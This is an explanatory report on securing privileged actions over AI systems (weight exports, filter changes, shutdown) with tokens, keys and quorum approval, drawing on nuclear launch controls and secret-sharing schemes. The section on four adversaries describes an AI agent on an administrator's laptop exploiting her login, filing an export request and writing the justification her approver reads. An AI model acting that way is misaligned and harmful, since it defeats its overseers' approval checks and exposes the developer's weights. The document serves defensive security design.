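# Hardware tokens, cryptographic keys and human approval for administrative control of AI systems

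## What a privileged action is and what the three checks do

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run the model. At the company that trained it, a few administrators can copy the file, change how the model behaves towards users, remove its safeguards or switch it off. Each of these is a privileged action, which is an administrative act that can expose, alter, release or stop an AI system.

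An administrator's password alone is weak protection for actions this consequential. A stronger arrangement, the three-part scheme, allows a privileged action only with a physical token, a cryptographic key and the approval of other people. Armed forces, banks and operators of internet infrastructure used these parts long before AI developers became interested in them. Whether three parts give more protection than one depends on what each part proves and whether an attacker who defeats one also defeats the others.

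### The actions worth guarding

The US standards agency NIST defines a privileged role in its general catalogue of security controls as one whose holder may perform security-relevant functions that ordinary users may not. Its examples are key management, account management and the administration of databases, networks and websites. An AI developer has all of these roles and several more that involve its models.

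Reading or exporting the weights is the hardest privileged action to undo. RAND (2024), a US research organization, singled out the weights for protection because they concentrate everything expensive about a model, and cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights avoids that expense. The thief would still have to pay to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand word fragments, and would need to know its architecture, which might be inferred from the weights. The developer cannot recall the stolen copy, and nobody monitors or restricts its use. By RAND's count, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their time had already leaked irreversibly. RAND also observed that most uses of a model do not require free read access to its full weights, so exports can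 be rare enough to make a slow and demanding check practical.

An administrator can rewrite a deployed model's standing instructions or turn off a safety filter without changing the model's weights. RUSI (2026), a British defense and security institute, distinguishes a model from the system around it, which includes the user interface, data pipelines and safety filters. These actions change the system but not the model, so a rule that covers only the weights file would miss them. Someone could also tamper with the weights, and RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists degraded performance and targeted attacks among the results.

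Starting a training run commits expensive hardware and produces new weights. The data and code that go into the run matter more than the approval to start it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft of a standard meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states, lists a model's inputs among the assets to protect because an adversary could use them to poison the model or plant a hidden backdoor. Approval of a training run therefore means little if the approver doesn't know which data and code it will use.

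A developer can release a model through a controlled interface and withdraw it later, or publish the weights, which lets anyone download, run and modify them. Once the weights are public, as RAND noted, there is no value in securing particular copies.

Requiring a second signature to shut down a model helps prevent unauthorized shutdowns, which cause outages and may be sabotage, but waiting for that signature may leave a dangerous system running. In its rule on dual authorization, NIST warns organizations to weigh the risk of requiring two people when safety calls for an immediate response. Applying the three checks with equal strictness will therefore not suit every privileged action, and shutting down a model is the most likely exception.

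### Who is asking, and whether it may happen

Authentication establishes who is making a request. NIST's *Glossary* defines it as a process in which a claimant proves possession and control of one or more authenticators, such as a password or a device, tied to an account. According to NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), a successful login gives reasonable assurance that the person logging in is the one who used the account before. Authorization is the separate decision to grant access.

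The three-part scheme does not correspond to the three authentication factors in textbooks, which are something a person knows, something they have and something they are. Those factors all concern identity. An engineer who enters a PIN, plugs in a device and presents a fingerprint has given good evidence of who she is, but no evidence about whether what she wants to do is wise. Human approval adds a judgment of the action by someone other than the person requesting it. NIST's catalogue also separates identity from approval. It lists dual authorization, which requires two authorized people to approve a command before it executes, under access enforcement, and puts logins in a different family. Systems make most authorization decisions automatically by looking up a person's role, but the three-part scheme deliberately returns some of those decisions to a person.

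The other two checks, the hardware token and the cryptographic key, overlap because a hardware token usually contains a cryptographic key. Counting the token and the key inside it separately counts the same check twice. To have three checks, the scheme needs a different key, held somewhere else, without which the action cannot happen. For an export, this can be the key that decrypts the stored weights.

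### Signatures, security keys, hardware modules and quorums

Public-key cryptography uses two linked numbers: a private key, which the owner keeps secret, and a public key, which the owner shares freely. Given a message *m*, the private key *sk* produces a signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Anyone with the public key *pk* can then compute Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if the matching private key signed exactly that message, so changing even one character makes it fail. Forging a signature without the private key is theoretically possible but computationally infeasible. NIST sets a minimum strength of 112 bits, meaning the best known attack should need on the order of 2<sup>112</sup> steps.

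A signature does not hide the message, and it does not stop someone from recording a signed message and sending it again. Login systems deal with the second problem by asking for a signature on something new each time. Suppose the engineer wants to log in. The company's server picks a random number, the challenge, and sends it to her laptop, which passes it to the small device in the USB port. She touches the device. It signs the number and returns the signature, and the server checks the signature against her public key and retires the number. An eavesdropper now has a valid signature on a challenge that the server will not accept twice. NIST requires challenges of at least 64 bits, about 18 billion billion possible values. (The actual login protocol also ties the response to the website's address.)

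The device in the USB port is a security key, and its private key never leaves it. NIST treats a key as non-exportable only if separate hardware generates, stores and uses it, software on the computer cannot reach it, and the computer cannot reprogram that hardware to release it. Malicious software on the laptop can still request a signature, so the device requires a touch. NIST wants an explicit action like this from the owner so that malware cannot use the device without her knowledge.

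A touch on a hardware token shows that somebody was there, but not what they believed they were agreeing to. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, a paper on approvals for AI agents, point out that the device signs the challenge without displaying it, so the person sees whatever the web page shows. A signature meant to count as an approval therefore needs two further properties. Binding ties the approval cryptographically to one exact action, so that it cannot authorize another. A trusted display shows the approver what the system will execute, on a screen whose content the requester cannot alter.

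A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant machine, usually in a data center, that stores an organization's keys and uses them only under set conditions. It plays roughly the same role for an organization as a security key does for a person. A developer can keep its weights encrypted on disk and the decryption key in an HSM, so that someone who steals the disk can't read the weights from it alone. But an impostor who meets the HSM's conditions can use the keys just as the rightful administrator can, and once a file has been decrypted, the HSM can't control what happens to the decrypted copy.

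One possible condition is a quorum (*m*-of-*n*), which requires any *m* of *n* named holders to take part. With three of five, the company can lose two holders to illness or resignation and still act, while an attacker has to win over three. Raising *m* makes abuse harder but deadlock more likely. A developer can enforce the rule with software that counts approvals, or with secret sharing, which splits the key so that fewer than *m* pieces reveal nothing about it. Thiergart and colleagues accept either method for dual authorization over weights. The methods differ in who can undermine them, since an administrator of the counting software may be able to change the count.

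The two-person rule is older and covers more than signatures. Under it, no one may perform a critical act, or have access to it, alone. Thiergart and colleagues apply the rule to rooms as well as commands, and want two authorized people present at all times in areas that house protected models. All these rules assume that the requester and the approver are different people. NIST's text on separation of duties, reproduced on the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* page, extends the idea to the staff who run the controls, so those who administer access should not also administer the audit records.

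### Independence

The number of checks means little if one attack can defeat several of them. For example, an account may require a password and a six-digit code from an app on the owner's phone. An attacker builds a copy of the login page and sends the owner a link. When the owner types the password and code into the false page, the attacker's server passes both to the real site before the code expires, and the real site opens a session for the attacker. NIST explains that this works because typing a code by hand does not bind it to the session in which the owner meant to use it, so an impostor can relay it. The password is something the owner knows and the code comes from something the owner has, but Kodathala and colleagues describe the two as one factor against this attacker.

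They define independence as the condition that obtaining one factor gives an attacker no advantage toward the others. In terms of probability, the chance of defeating two checks is the chance of defeating the first, multiplied by the chance of defeating the second given that the first has fallen. If each falls to one attempt in a hundred and the two are independent, both fall to one attempt in ten thousand. If the second always falls with the first, the figure is back to one in a hundred, and the second check has added only inconvenience. (The hundreds are invented. Nobody has measured such rates for weight exports.)

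Independence therefore depends on where a check is kept and what the attacker can reach. Kodathala and colleagues give the example of a passkey, a login key of the same signing type, stored on the computer where an AI agent runs. The passkey is a possession factor by the textbook definition, but it gives no independence against that agent. The same applies to the three-part scheme. If the engineer's laptop holds the token, the software that talks to the HSM and the chat window where her colleague clicks "approve", whoever controls the laptop may control much of all three checks. An administrator who can both register new tokens and edit the list of approvers is a similar weak point, however many checks the policy requires.

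### One export, four adversaries

An engineer wants to export a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights from one point in training, to a partner's data center for testing. She logs in with her security key and files a request that names the checkpoint and the destination. A colleague reads it and approves or refuses. An HSM will not unlock the key that decrypts the checkpoint for transfer until the colleague approves. A complete procedure has more steps, but these are enough to show what each adversary would have to overcome.

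To use the official route, an outside thief must steal the engineer's security key or take over her session after she logs in, get the HSM to unlock the decryption key, and get her colleague to approve a request that seems to come from her. A thief with more resources has more reason to avoid this route. Thiergart and colleagues plan for operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, and such an attacker may look for a machine that already holds the weights in usable form because it is training or serving the model. The three checks protect only the official route, so in the same draft they also call for a physical limit on how fast data can leave the protected area. This works because the files are so large. At an assumed one megabit per second, a two-terabyte checkpoint would take about 185 days to get out.

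If the engineer herself is malicious, she has her own token and her login is genuine. If the HSM unlocks the key for any approved request, that check will not stop her either. The only remaining obstacle is the colleague who must approve the request, whom she has to deceive or recruit. Authentication is not designed to stop insiders. NIST states that its login guidelines do not protect against people who willingly share their credentials, and that few technical controls can detect or prevent such sharing. Dual authorization is meant to guard against insiders, but it can fail if the two people collude. NIST suggests rotating the duty so that an insider cannot count on having a particular partner.

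A coerced or careless approver removes the third check, human approval. An outsider would still need the token and the decryption key, but a malicious insider already has both, so no check remains. Requiring a quorum of approvers helps against coercion because the attacker must threaten more people. It helps less against carelessness, since each approver may assume that another has read the request. Even when the screen accurately describes a harmful export, a person can still approve it.

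The fourth adversary is an AI agent running on an administrator's machine. An AI agent is a model that acts through tools such as a shell, a browser or a payment account, and it may act against its user's interests because of a fault in its training or instructions hidden in something it has read. Thiergart and colleagues class misaligned or compromised models as a distinct form of insider threat, though the first version of their draft contains no measures specific to them. Access control often does not distinguish the agent from its user, since NIST's rules treat a process acting on someone's behalf as an active party alongside the user, with whatever access the policy allows it. If the engineer has already logged in, the agent on her laptop does not have to defeat the login. It cannot touch the security key, but it can wait for her to do so, file the export request and write the explanation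 that her colleague will read. The HSM's approval requirement keeps the decryption key from the agent only if the approval comes from a device and a channel the agent does not control.

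## Nuclear weapons from the 1960s: coded locks and the two-person rule

The US armed forces faced a similar problem in the 1950s. Anyone standing next to a nuclear weapon might be able to use it, so permission had to come from somewhere that person did not control. Over about twenty years, they developed an arrangement with all three parts of the scheme: officers hold keys and sealed cards, secret codes arrive from outside, and people work in pairs.

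### Always and never

*Nuclear Surety*, a Department of Defense handbook chapter, sets out what insiders call the always/never rule, under which a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorizes it, and never at any other time or for any other reason. "Never" covers both accidents and misuse. The department accepts at most a one-in-a-billion chance that a weapon will detonate prematurely in normal conditions over its lifetime, and a one-in-a-million chance in a given accident, such as a plane crash. When a bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs crashed in North Carolina in 1961, only one of four safety mechanisms worked, according to declassified documents reported by the news site Common Dreams (2014). Mechanisms that prevent detonation in a crash may not stop a thief from setting off the weapon, so deliberate misuse needs separate controls.

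Each half of the rule makes the other harder to meet. Locks can jam, and codes may not arrive. Suppose a launch depends on three checks, each independently working 99 times in 100 when a real order comes. All three will work only about 97 times in 100 (0.99³ ≈ 0.970). Dropping a check improves that figure but also removes an obstacle to launching without an order. Likewise, letting a deputy give the order if the president is dead is useful in a war, but in peacetime it adds a person who might give the order without authority. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, the political scientist Scott Sagan concluded that political leaders had asked the military commands to do the impossible.

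### From a sentry to a coded lock

Fred Iklé, who studied the risk of accidental or unauthorized nuclear detonation at RAND, recalled that until 1957 a single airman might have had access to a weapon with no lock on it. His essay is quoted in a blog post, Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion* (2005). He had recommended that two people always control the critical equipment and that weapons carry coded locks, and he credited the Air force general Curtis LeMay with putting every recommendation into effect. The historian Alex Wellerstein's archive dates the memorandum to October 1958, and its entry, *Ikle (RAND), “On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation”* (2018), confirms that Iklé proposed locks. The encyclopedia article *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental* also places the start of the two-person rule in the late 1950s. But the locks took much longer to put in place than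 Iklé's account suggests.

The Department of Defense's two-person rule requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a weapon, and each must know the task well enough to detect an incorrect or unauthorized act by the other.

The two-person rule could not ensure US control of a weapon on an ally's runway. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* opens with American visits to airfields in Germany and Turkey, where aircraft stood ready to take off with live nuclear weapons and foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only sign of US control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry at the German airfield said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to leave without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

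President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until there were plans to fit them with locks. According to the National Security Archive, a research library of declassified documents, officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a psychotic individual might try to fire one. Members of Congress were also concerned that the United States had lost legal possession of the weapons on allied fighter-bombers, according to text from the archive reposted by OpEdNews.

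On 6 June 1962, Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether held by American or allied forces. These locks, called permissive action links (PALs), are devices in or on a weapon that prevent anyone from arming or launching it without a prescribed code. The order was National Security Action Memorandum 160, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). It came four months before the Cuban missile crisis, although Anderson presents it as a response to that crisis.

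Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had sent him a paper listing four things such a lock might do, from the least to the most technically difficult. It could stop a single psychotic, satisfy the legal requirement of US control, prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in battle, or make a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that had seized it. Wiesner thought existing safeguards already met the first aim at least in part, and that the last would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tampered with the lock. He recommended starting with what was available. Bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number, and some other weapons would get a combination lock over the socket for an arming plug. The full program would cost about $23 million and finish in August 1964.

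*Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*, a catalogue entry in The President and the Bomb, records that the National Security Council gave the program the highest national priority in March 1963. Progress was slow nonetheless. Anderson reports that twenty years after development began, about half the US warheads in Europe still had four-digit code locks.

A coded lock can prevent unauthorized use of a weapon even if the sentry's judgment or loyalty fails. The sentry has to recognize an unauthorized act, decide within seconds and be willing to shoot, and an attacker can kill him or win him over. If the code is kept at a distant headquarters, attackers who overrun the airfield won't find it there. The sentry still matters, because a thief with enough time can start taking the weapon apart.

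This advantage disappears if the code is kept beside the weapon. Wiesner told Kennedy that any level of command could hold the combination, including the American custodian in the field, and that releasing it to the custodian would keep the weapons as ready to use as they already were. He meant to reassure people who feared delay, but releasing the code this way would also return control to its old level.

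### Limited tries and disabling features

Early PALs had short codes. According to a declassified list on The President and the Bomb, a website about US nuclear command, the Category A lock on the Pershing missile had a single four-digit code. The later Category D accepted any of six codes, each six digits long. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference site, the Category F lock had a twelve-digit code, and PALs from later versions of Category B onward locked users out after a limited number of wrong tries.

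The limit on wrong tries matters more than the extra digits. A thief who tries one code every ten seconds will get through all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 28 hours. With a hypothetical limit of five wrong tries, his chance of success is five in 10,000, however long he keeps the weapon. With the same limit, his chance against a Category D lock, which has six valid codes among a million, would be about three in 100,000.

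An attacker who could cut around the lock would not need to guess the code, so designers placed the locks deep inside the weapons and added ways to ruin a weapon during an attack. On some weapons, a person can trigger a command that disables essential components. Others have what the Department of Defense calls an active protection system, which senses tampering and destroys critical parts without human action. Anderson describes a control device carried in airborne command posts. Tests showed that chip fragments one millimeter across survived its self-destruction, so programmers split the secret keys into two parts and stored them more than a millimeter apart. He also quotes a belief, which outsiders cannot test, that a thief with the weapon, its drawings and the skills of a national laboratory still could not detonate it without the code.

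A technician who opens a weapon to replace its power supply may learn its code, so giving every weapon the same code would be dangerous. But the president needs to release many weapons with one message. Anderson describes a solution in which a system derives each weapon's code from a master code by a one-way computation, so that someone who learns one weapon's code can't work out the master code. US systems use public-key cryptography for this.

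### A launch, step by step

The Minuteman, an intercontinental missile in an underground silo, shows how the parts work together. Two officers in a buried control center are responsible for a group of missiles. Bruce Blair, later a prominent critic of US launch procedures, was one of these officers in the early 1970s. According to the National Park Service, his center had ten missiles and backup responsibility for forty more. The sequence described here was used after a change in 1977.

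The president alone decides whether to launch, and this step relies on human judgment. Staff then send a coded order, the emergency action message, which also carries the code that unlocks the missiles. Blair (2015) compares the message's length to that of a tweet.

The two officers must next check that the message is genuine. They keep a sealed authenticator, a packet containing secret characters, in a safe with two locks, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of an online encyclopedia. Each officer opens one lock, and together they break the seal and compare the characters with those in the message. The packet and the keys to the safe are tokens, and the characters are a code. The comparison requires two attentive people but almost no judgment, because they only check whether the characters match. A match confirms that the order is authentic but not that it is wise.

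The officers then dial the unlock code into a panel and turn a switch that enables the missiles. This step depends only on the code, and without the correct one the missiles will not respond to any launch command.

To launch a missile, both officers must turn keys. The keys are tokens, and either officer can withhold consent by refusing to turn one. Wellerstein (2018) notes in *Two-man rule* that the crew of the older Titan II missile had to turn two keys at the same moment, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. In the Minuteman force, a second crew in another control center normally has to turn its keys as well, so a launch takes four people in two places.

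Finally, the warhead arms only after sensing the acceleration and other effects of its expected flight, so the code alone would not let a thief arm it on the ground. Anderson summarizes the American rule as authorization (the president's permission), environment (the right physical surroundings) and intent (an unambiguous command from the officer in charge).

The safeguards are strongest before the president gives an order. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that the danger of unauthorized launch grows after a first limited strike, when commanders need the flexibility that tight control denies them. The two-person rule applies at every level below the president, whose decision needs nobody's consent. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, called for major changes to restrain a president who wanted to strike first without apparent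 cause.

### The code of eight zeros

Before 1977 the unlocking step may have provided no check. *Permissive link for Minuteman* (Rizzuto) summarizes an August 1963 memorandum in which the Defense Department put off deciding on coded locks for the missile until it had a feasibility report. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), Blair, a former launch officer, recounted asking Robert McNamara, defense secretary in the 1960s, what he had believed about the missile's locks at the time. Blair claimed that the Air Force had fitted the locks and set every code to 00000000. The Air Force later told Congress that no crew had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman.

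Blair replied in 2015 with extracts from the Air Force's own documents. A 1973 revision of the Minuteman manual lists 00000000 as the normal setting of the code switches. Its launch checklist includes turning the enable switch but has no step for entering a different code first, while the March 1978 checklist does. The strongest evidence is in the official history for 1977 of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles. It describes a program to end the control centers' "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from them. The program would have been pointless unless the crews already had everything they needed to launch. The extracts come from one party to the dispute, but they are specific, and the Air Force's denial, as Blair reports it, does not explain them.

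Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who has studied the locks, pointed out in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004) that Blair had confused PALs with use control systems. A PAL protects the weapon itself, chiefly against capture, while the Minuteman code controlled the crew's ability to launch. The zeros are therefore evidence that an insider control can exist in the hardware and stop nobody, because every insider knows the code. They are not evidence that thieves could have armed stolen American warheads.

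The 1977 change came from an effort to save money. Strategic Air Command wanted fewer crews, so the remaining officers would need to sleep on duty. The two-person rule did not hold while one officer slept, and the command moved the code out of the control center to compensate. Blair adds that crews had been sleeping on duty all along and that the Air Force had ignored it. If he is right, a missile crew before 1977 sometimes had only one officer awake, with the code printed in the manual.

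### When the second person fails

The two-person rule depends on both people knowing the work and doing it. In 2014 the Air Force disclosed that missile launch officers had cheated on their proficiency tests. A score obtained by cheating is little evidence that an officer would notice a partner's mistake, and the officers had also helped one another evade a control. The cheating does not show that any of them would have joined an unauthorized launch.

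The Air Force had a plainer failure in 2007, when a plane flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six live nuclear warheads that everyone took for dummies. Anderson counts five checks that should have caught the error. The storage handlers worked from an outdated schedule, and the ground crew started moving the missiles without waiting for the inspection to finish. Those who should have looked through the glass ports at the warheads did not. The driver called in the identification numbers, but nobody at the control center checked them, and the navigator looked only at the wing with the dummies. The five checks were not independent, since the airmen had replaced the official procedure with an informal one and each relied on the others. (Later studies have measured how reliable a second person is.)

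### Screening against collusion

To guard against collusion, the military screens anyone who may serve as one of the two people. The Department of Defense requires a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a review of the personnel file, proof of qualifications and an interview before it certifies someone for nuclear duties. Supervisors continue to evaluate certified people and remove anyone who no longer meets the standard. Only certified people may be near the weapons without an escort, so both members of a pair have been screened.

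If one officer in 1,000 would take part in an unauthorized launch, two officers paired at random would both be willing about once in a million pairings. Screening that kept out nine of every ten such people would reduce this to once in 100 million. (These rates are also invented.) The calculation assumes that one officer's willingness is independent of the other's, but a recruiter or a shared grievance could make both willing. Screening also looks at people one at a time, so it may find debt, illness or disloyalty but miss habits that a group shares. The officers who cheated and slept on duty had all passed it.

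### Britain's submarines

The officers of a British missile submarine can fire its missiles if they agree among themselves, without the code from outside the boat that American crews need. Anderson reports that the officers control the safes holding the material needed to arm the missiles, along with a letter from the prime minister on when to use them.

The British case against PALs starts with the submarines' purpose, which is to retaliate after an enemy has destroyed the country. Anderson explains that British officials feared the American system could leave a commander unable to arm his missiles because the government that would send the code had been destroyed. The original reasons for PALs also carry less weight at sea, where no foreign pilot controls the weapons and a thief would have to capture a submerged vessel. An enemy also has less to gain from destroying London first if it knows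 that the submarines can fire without a code from London.

Without a coded lock, only the officers' discipline prevents a launch without orders. During the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59. In Anderson's account, the captain believed that war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. He needed the agreement of the two other senior officers on board, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. Supporters of human control can point out that the rule worked, but it worked because Arkhipov refused, and a lock whose code was held in Moscow would not have depended on his decision.

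### What carries over to AI developers

The nuclear safeguard that transfers best to AI systems is keeping the code from the people beside the weapon. A developer that stores the key to a model's encrypted weights where the administrator requesting it can read it has repeated the arrangement that the Air Force ended in 1977. Limits on wrong tries transfer just as easily because they depend only on the lock, but a thief who has copied an encrypted file can guess on his own computers, where nothing limits his attempts. Screening transfers only in part, because a company can investigate the few people who approve exports but has less power than an armed force to monitor them afterward or order them to report on one another.

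Launch crews also rehearse constantly but handle almost no real requests, so a genuine order would be extraordinary. Administrators at an AI developer routinely handle genuine requests, which leaves much more room for the kind of inattention seen in 2007. The rarity of real orders also makes the nuclear record hard to interpret. Rowan (2015) observes in *A Perfect Record* that no nuclear warhead has ever detonated by accident. This is little evidence of how well the locks resist deliberate misuse, because nobody knows how many people have seriously tried to defeat them.

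The largest difference between nuclear weapons and model weights is that weights can be copied. A stolen warhead is missing from its rack, and guards have orders to recover it. If they fail, the weapon may destroy its own critical parts, leaving the thief with nothing usable. A developer has no similar way to recover or disable stolen weights, so nearly all the protection has to work before the first copy leaves. The developer can control exports more strictly than a missile force can control the use of its weapons, because an export can usually wait. An order to stop a dangerous model is closer to the "always" half of the nuclear rule, which requires weapons to work when their use is authorized.

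## Splitting cryptographic keys among people, 1979 to 2026

The US Air Force could keep launch codes away from its missile crews because a distant headquarters could send them when needed. Most organizations have no such headquarters, so someone on the staff has to hold each important key. Anyone with the only copy could misuse or lose it. Extra copies make loss less likely but theft easier. In 1979 two cryptographers, Adi Shamir and G. R. Blakley, each published a method of secret sharing, which divides a key among several holders so that only a quorum of them can recover it.

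### A secret on a straight line

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that any six can open but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, every group of five must lack the key to at least one lock. Two different groups can't lack the key to the same lock, because together they include at least six people, who must be able to open every lock. There are 462 ways to choose five people from eleven, so the cabinet needs 462 locks. Each scientist needs 252 keys, one for each group of five that can be drawn from the other ten.

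Shamir's scheme used geometry instead of padlocks. The secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets one other point on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and read off the secret, but one holder alone cannot, because any number of lines pass through a single point. A quorum of three needs a parabola, and a quorum of *m* needs a polynomial of degree *m* − 1.

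The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number. Take the prime 17, the secret 11 and a randomly chosen slope of 5. The line is *f*(*x*) = 11 + 5*x*, and the first three shares are:

- *f*(1) = 16, so the first holder gets (1, 16).
- *f*(2) = 21, which leaves 4, so the second gets (2, 4).
- *f*(3) = 26, which leaves 9, so the third gets (3, 9).

Suppose the first and third holders meet. From the first point to the third, the horizontal change is 2 and the vertical change is 9 − 16 = −7. Using remainders after division by 17, −7 is the same as 10, so the slope is 10 ÷ 2 = 5. Moving one step left from the first point gives 16 − 5 = 11, the secret.

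The first holder alone cannot narrow the secret down. If the secret were 0, the slope would have to be 16, and if it were 1, the slope would have to be 15. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely, so seeing the share leaves every secret as likely as before. More computing power would not help, because no calculation on this share alone can reveal the secret. Most cryptography instead depends on a calculation taking too long to finish.

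Shamir also showed that a company can issue new shares of the same secret by choosing a new line through it, so a thief who copies one old share and one new share can't combine them. For a robust arrangement he suggested *n* = 2*m* − 1 holders, such as four-of-seven. If accidents destroy three of the seven shares and thieves copy three of the remaining four, the owners can still recover the key but the thieves can't.

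The basic method relies on the holders to give their true shares. If the third holder hands over 10 instead of 9, the same calculation produces 2 with no sign of an error, and the group finds out only when the key fails.

### Signing without assembling the key

Secret sharing protects a key in storage, but the holders normally have to reassemble the key to use it. Shamir imagined a company that signs its checks digitally. Each executive carries a magnetic card with one share, and a machine accepts any three cards, rebuilds the signing key, signs the check and destroys the key. He argued that the machine needs no protection against inspection because it contains no secret, which is true between signatures. While signing, however, the machine holds the whole key, and someone who had tampered with it beforehand could keep a copy.

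Threshold signatures let the holders of a split key sign without ever rebuilding it. Each holder computes part of a signature, and the parts combine into a complete one. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies one such method. It is RFC 9591, an informational document in the internet's main series of technical specifications.

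FROST produces Schnorr signatures, a common type of digital signature. To sign alone, the owner of a secret key *s* picks a fresh random number *r* and computes *z* = *r* + *c* × *s*. Here *c* is a hash of the message, the public key and a disguised form of *r*, so a different message gives a different *c*. Anyone with the public key can check *z* without learning *r* or *s*.

Let the secret key be the 11 from the earlier example, and let the first and third holders sign. Recovering a secret from two known points amounts to multiplying each share by a fixed weight and adding the results. For this pair the weights are 10 and 8. The first holder computes 10 × 16 = 160, which leaves 7, and the third computes 8 × 9 = 72, which leaves 4. Those numbers add up to 11, but neither holder tells the other their number. Each picks a random number instead, say 4 and 6, and suppose that *c* comes out as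 3. The first holder announces 4 + 3 × 7 = 25, which leaves 8. The third announces 6 + 3 × 4 = 18, which leaves 1. The sum is 9. An owner of the whole key who had picked *r* = 10 would have computed 10 + 3 × 11 = 43, which also leaves 9. (Real keys are numbers of more than 70 digits, and FROST gives each holder two random numbers to defeat attacks that mix several signing sessions.)

The random numbers must be new each time. If the first holder used 4 again when *c* was 5, the answer would be 4 + 5 × 7 = 39, which leaves a remainder of 5. A dishonest partner could subtract the two answers, divide by the difference in *c* and get 7. An earlier draft, *Two-Round Threshold Schnorr Signatures with FROST* (Goldberg and Wood, 2022), made signing unpredictable because otherwise a single malicious participant could recover the key.

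Each partial answer depends on *c*, which depends on the message, so a holder's contribution counts only toward that message. Threshold signatures therefore provide binding, unlike a machine that merely rebuilds the key. They don't provide a trusted display, so a holder whose computer shows one message and signs another still contributes to the second. Cryptocurrency wallets with several signers have the same weakness.

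The claim that the whole key never exists in one place also depends on how the key was generated. If one computer generates it and deals out the shares, that computer once held the whole key. The holders can avoid this by generating their shares jointly. Because the signature they produce together looks exactly like an ordinary Schnorr signature, according to the *FROST Interactive Explainer*, it doesn't record who signed. An organization that wants to hold its approvers accountable needs a separate log.

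### Smartcards and bank key components

Many organizations that use quorums keep the whole key inside an HSM and configure the HSM to require a set number of people before the key can be used. Each holder gets a smartcard carrying a credential. To use the key, holders insert their cards one after another and usually type a PIN. The HSM checks each credential and makes the key available once it has the required number.

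A card quorum is only as strong as the HSM that enforces it, because the HSM holds the complete key and a thief who can break into it needs no cards. In a three-of-five secret-sharing scheme, thieves with two shares learn nothing about the key, whatever equipment they own. A card quorum does, however, let the key stay in the HSM at all times, even during signing.

Banks have long protected the keys that encrypt customers' PINs with two rules, which the payment card industry's security requirements still impose. Dual control is the two-person rule applied to a key. Split knowledge means that each person knows only one component of the key, and that component reveals nothing about the whole. If two officers open a safe together and find the full key written on a sheet of paper, they have followed dual control but broken split knowledge, because both can read the key. If two envelopes each hold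 one component and one clerk collects both, the knowledge was split but nobody enforced dual control.

To make the components, a bank generates two random strings of bits. It combines them into the key by writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ, so components 1011 and 0110 produce the key 1101. Someone who knows only 1011 can't rule out any of the sixteen possible four-bit keys, because each could result from some second component. Cutting the key in half would be much weaker, since someone with half of a 128-bit key would have 2<sup>64</sup> possibilities left to try instead of 2<sup>128</sup>. The bank needs every component to rebuild the key, so losing one means losing the key unless the bank has kept a backup with other custodians.

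### The root key of the internet's address book

The most thoroughly documented quorum protects the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that computers can detect forged answers. Signatures at each level authenticate the keys of the level below, starting at the root zone with the root key signing key (KSK). Anyone who stole the KSK's private half and could also intercept internet traffic could make false answers look genuine.

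Public Technical Identifiers operates the root key as part of the IANA functions. It is an affiliate of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names. Verisign, a US company, holds a second key that signs the contents of the root zone. The root key signs only Verisign's keys, so the operator can keep this more important key offline. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, staff and outside representatives normally meet four times a year, each time to sign the keys for one quarter.

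One proposal the operator considered, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6* (2008), would have given each of several organizations a fragment of the root key. The design in use keeps complete copies in HSMs at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia, and requires a quorum to activate them. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets that quorum at three of seven crypto officers. Each site has its own seven officers, who must come from separate organizations unaffiliated with Public Technical Identifiers, ICANN or Verisign.

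Before a ceremony, Verisign prepares the public keys for the coming quarter. CircleID (2023) describes nine bundles, each covering about ten days and overlapping the next by at least five. The operator must verify that the bundles came from Verisign, using either proof that traces back to the previous keys or confirmation from Verisign's recognized representatives. Otherwise, the officers might activate the HSM for an impostor's keys.

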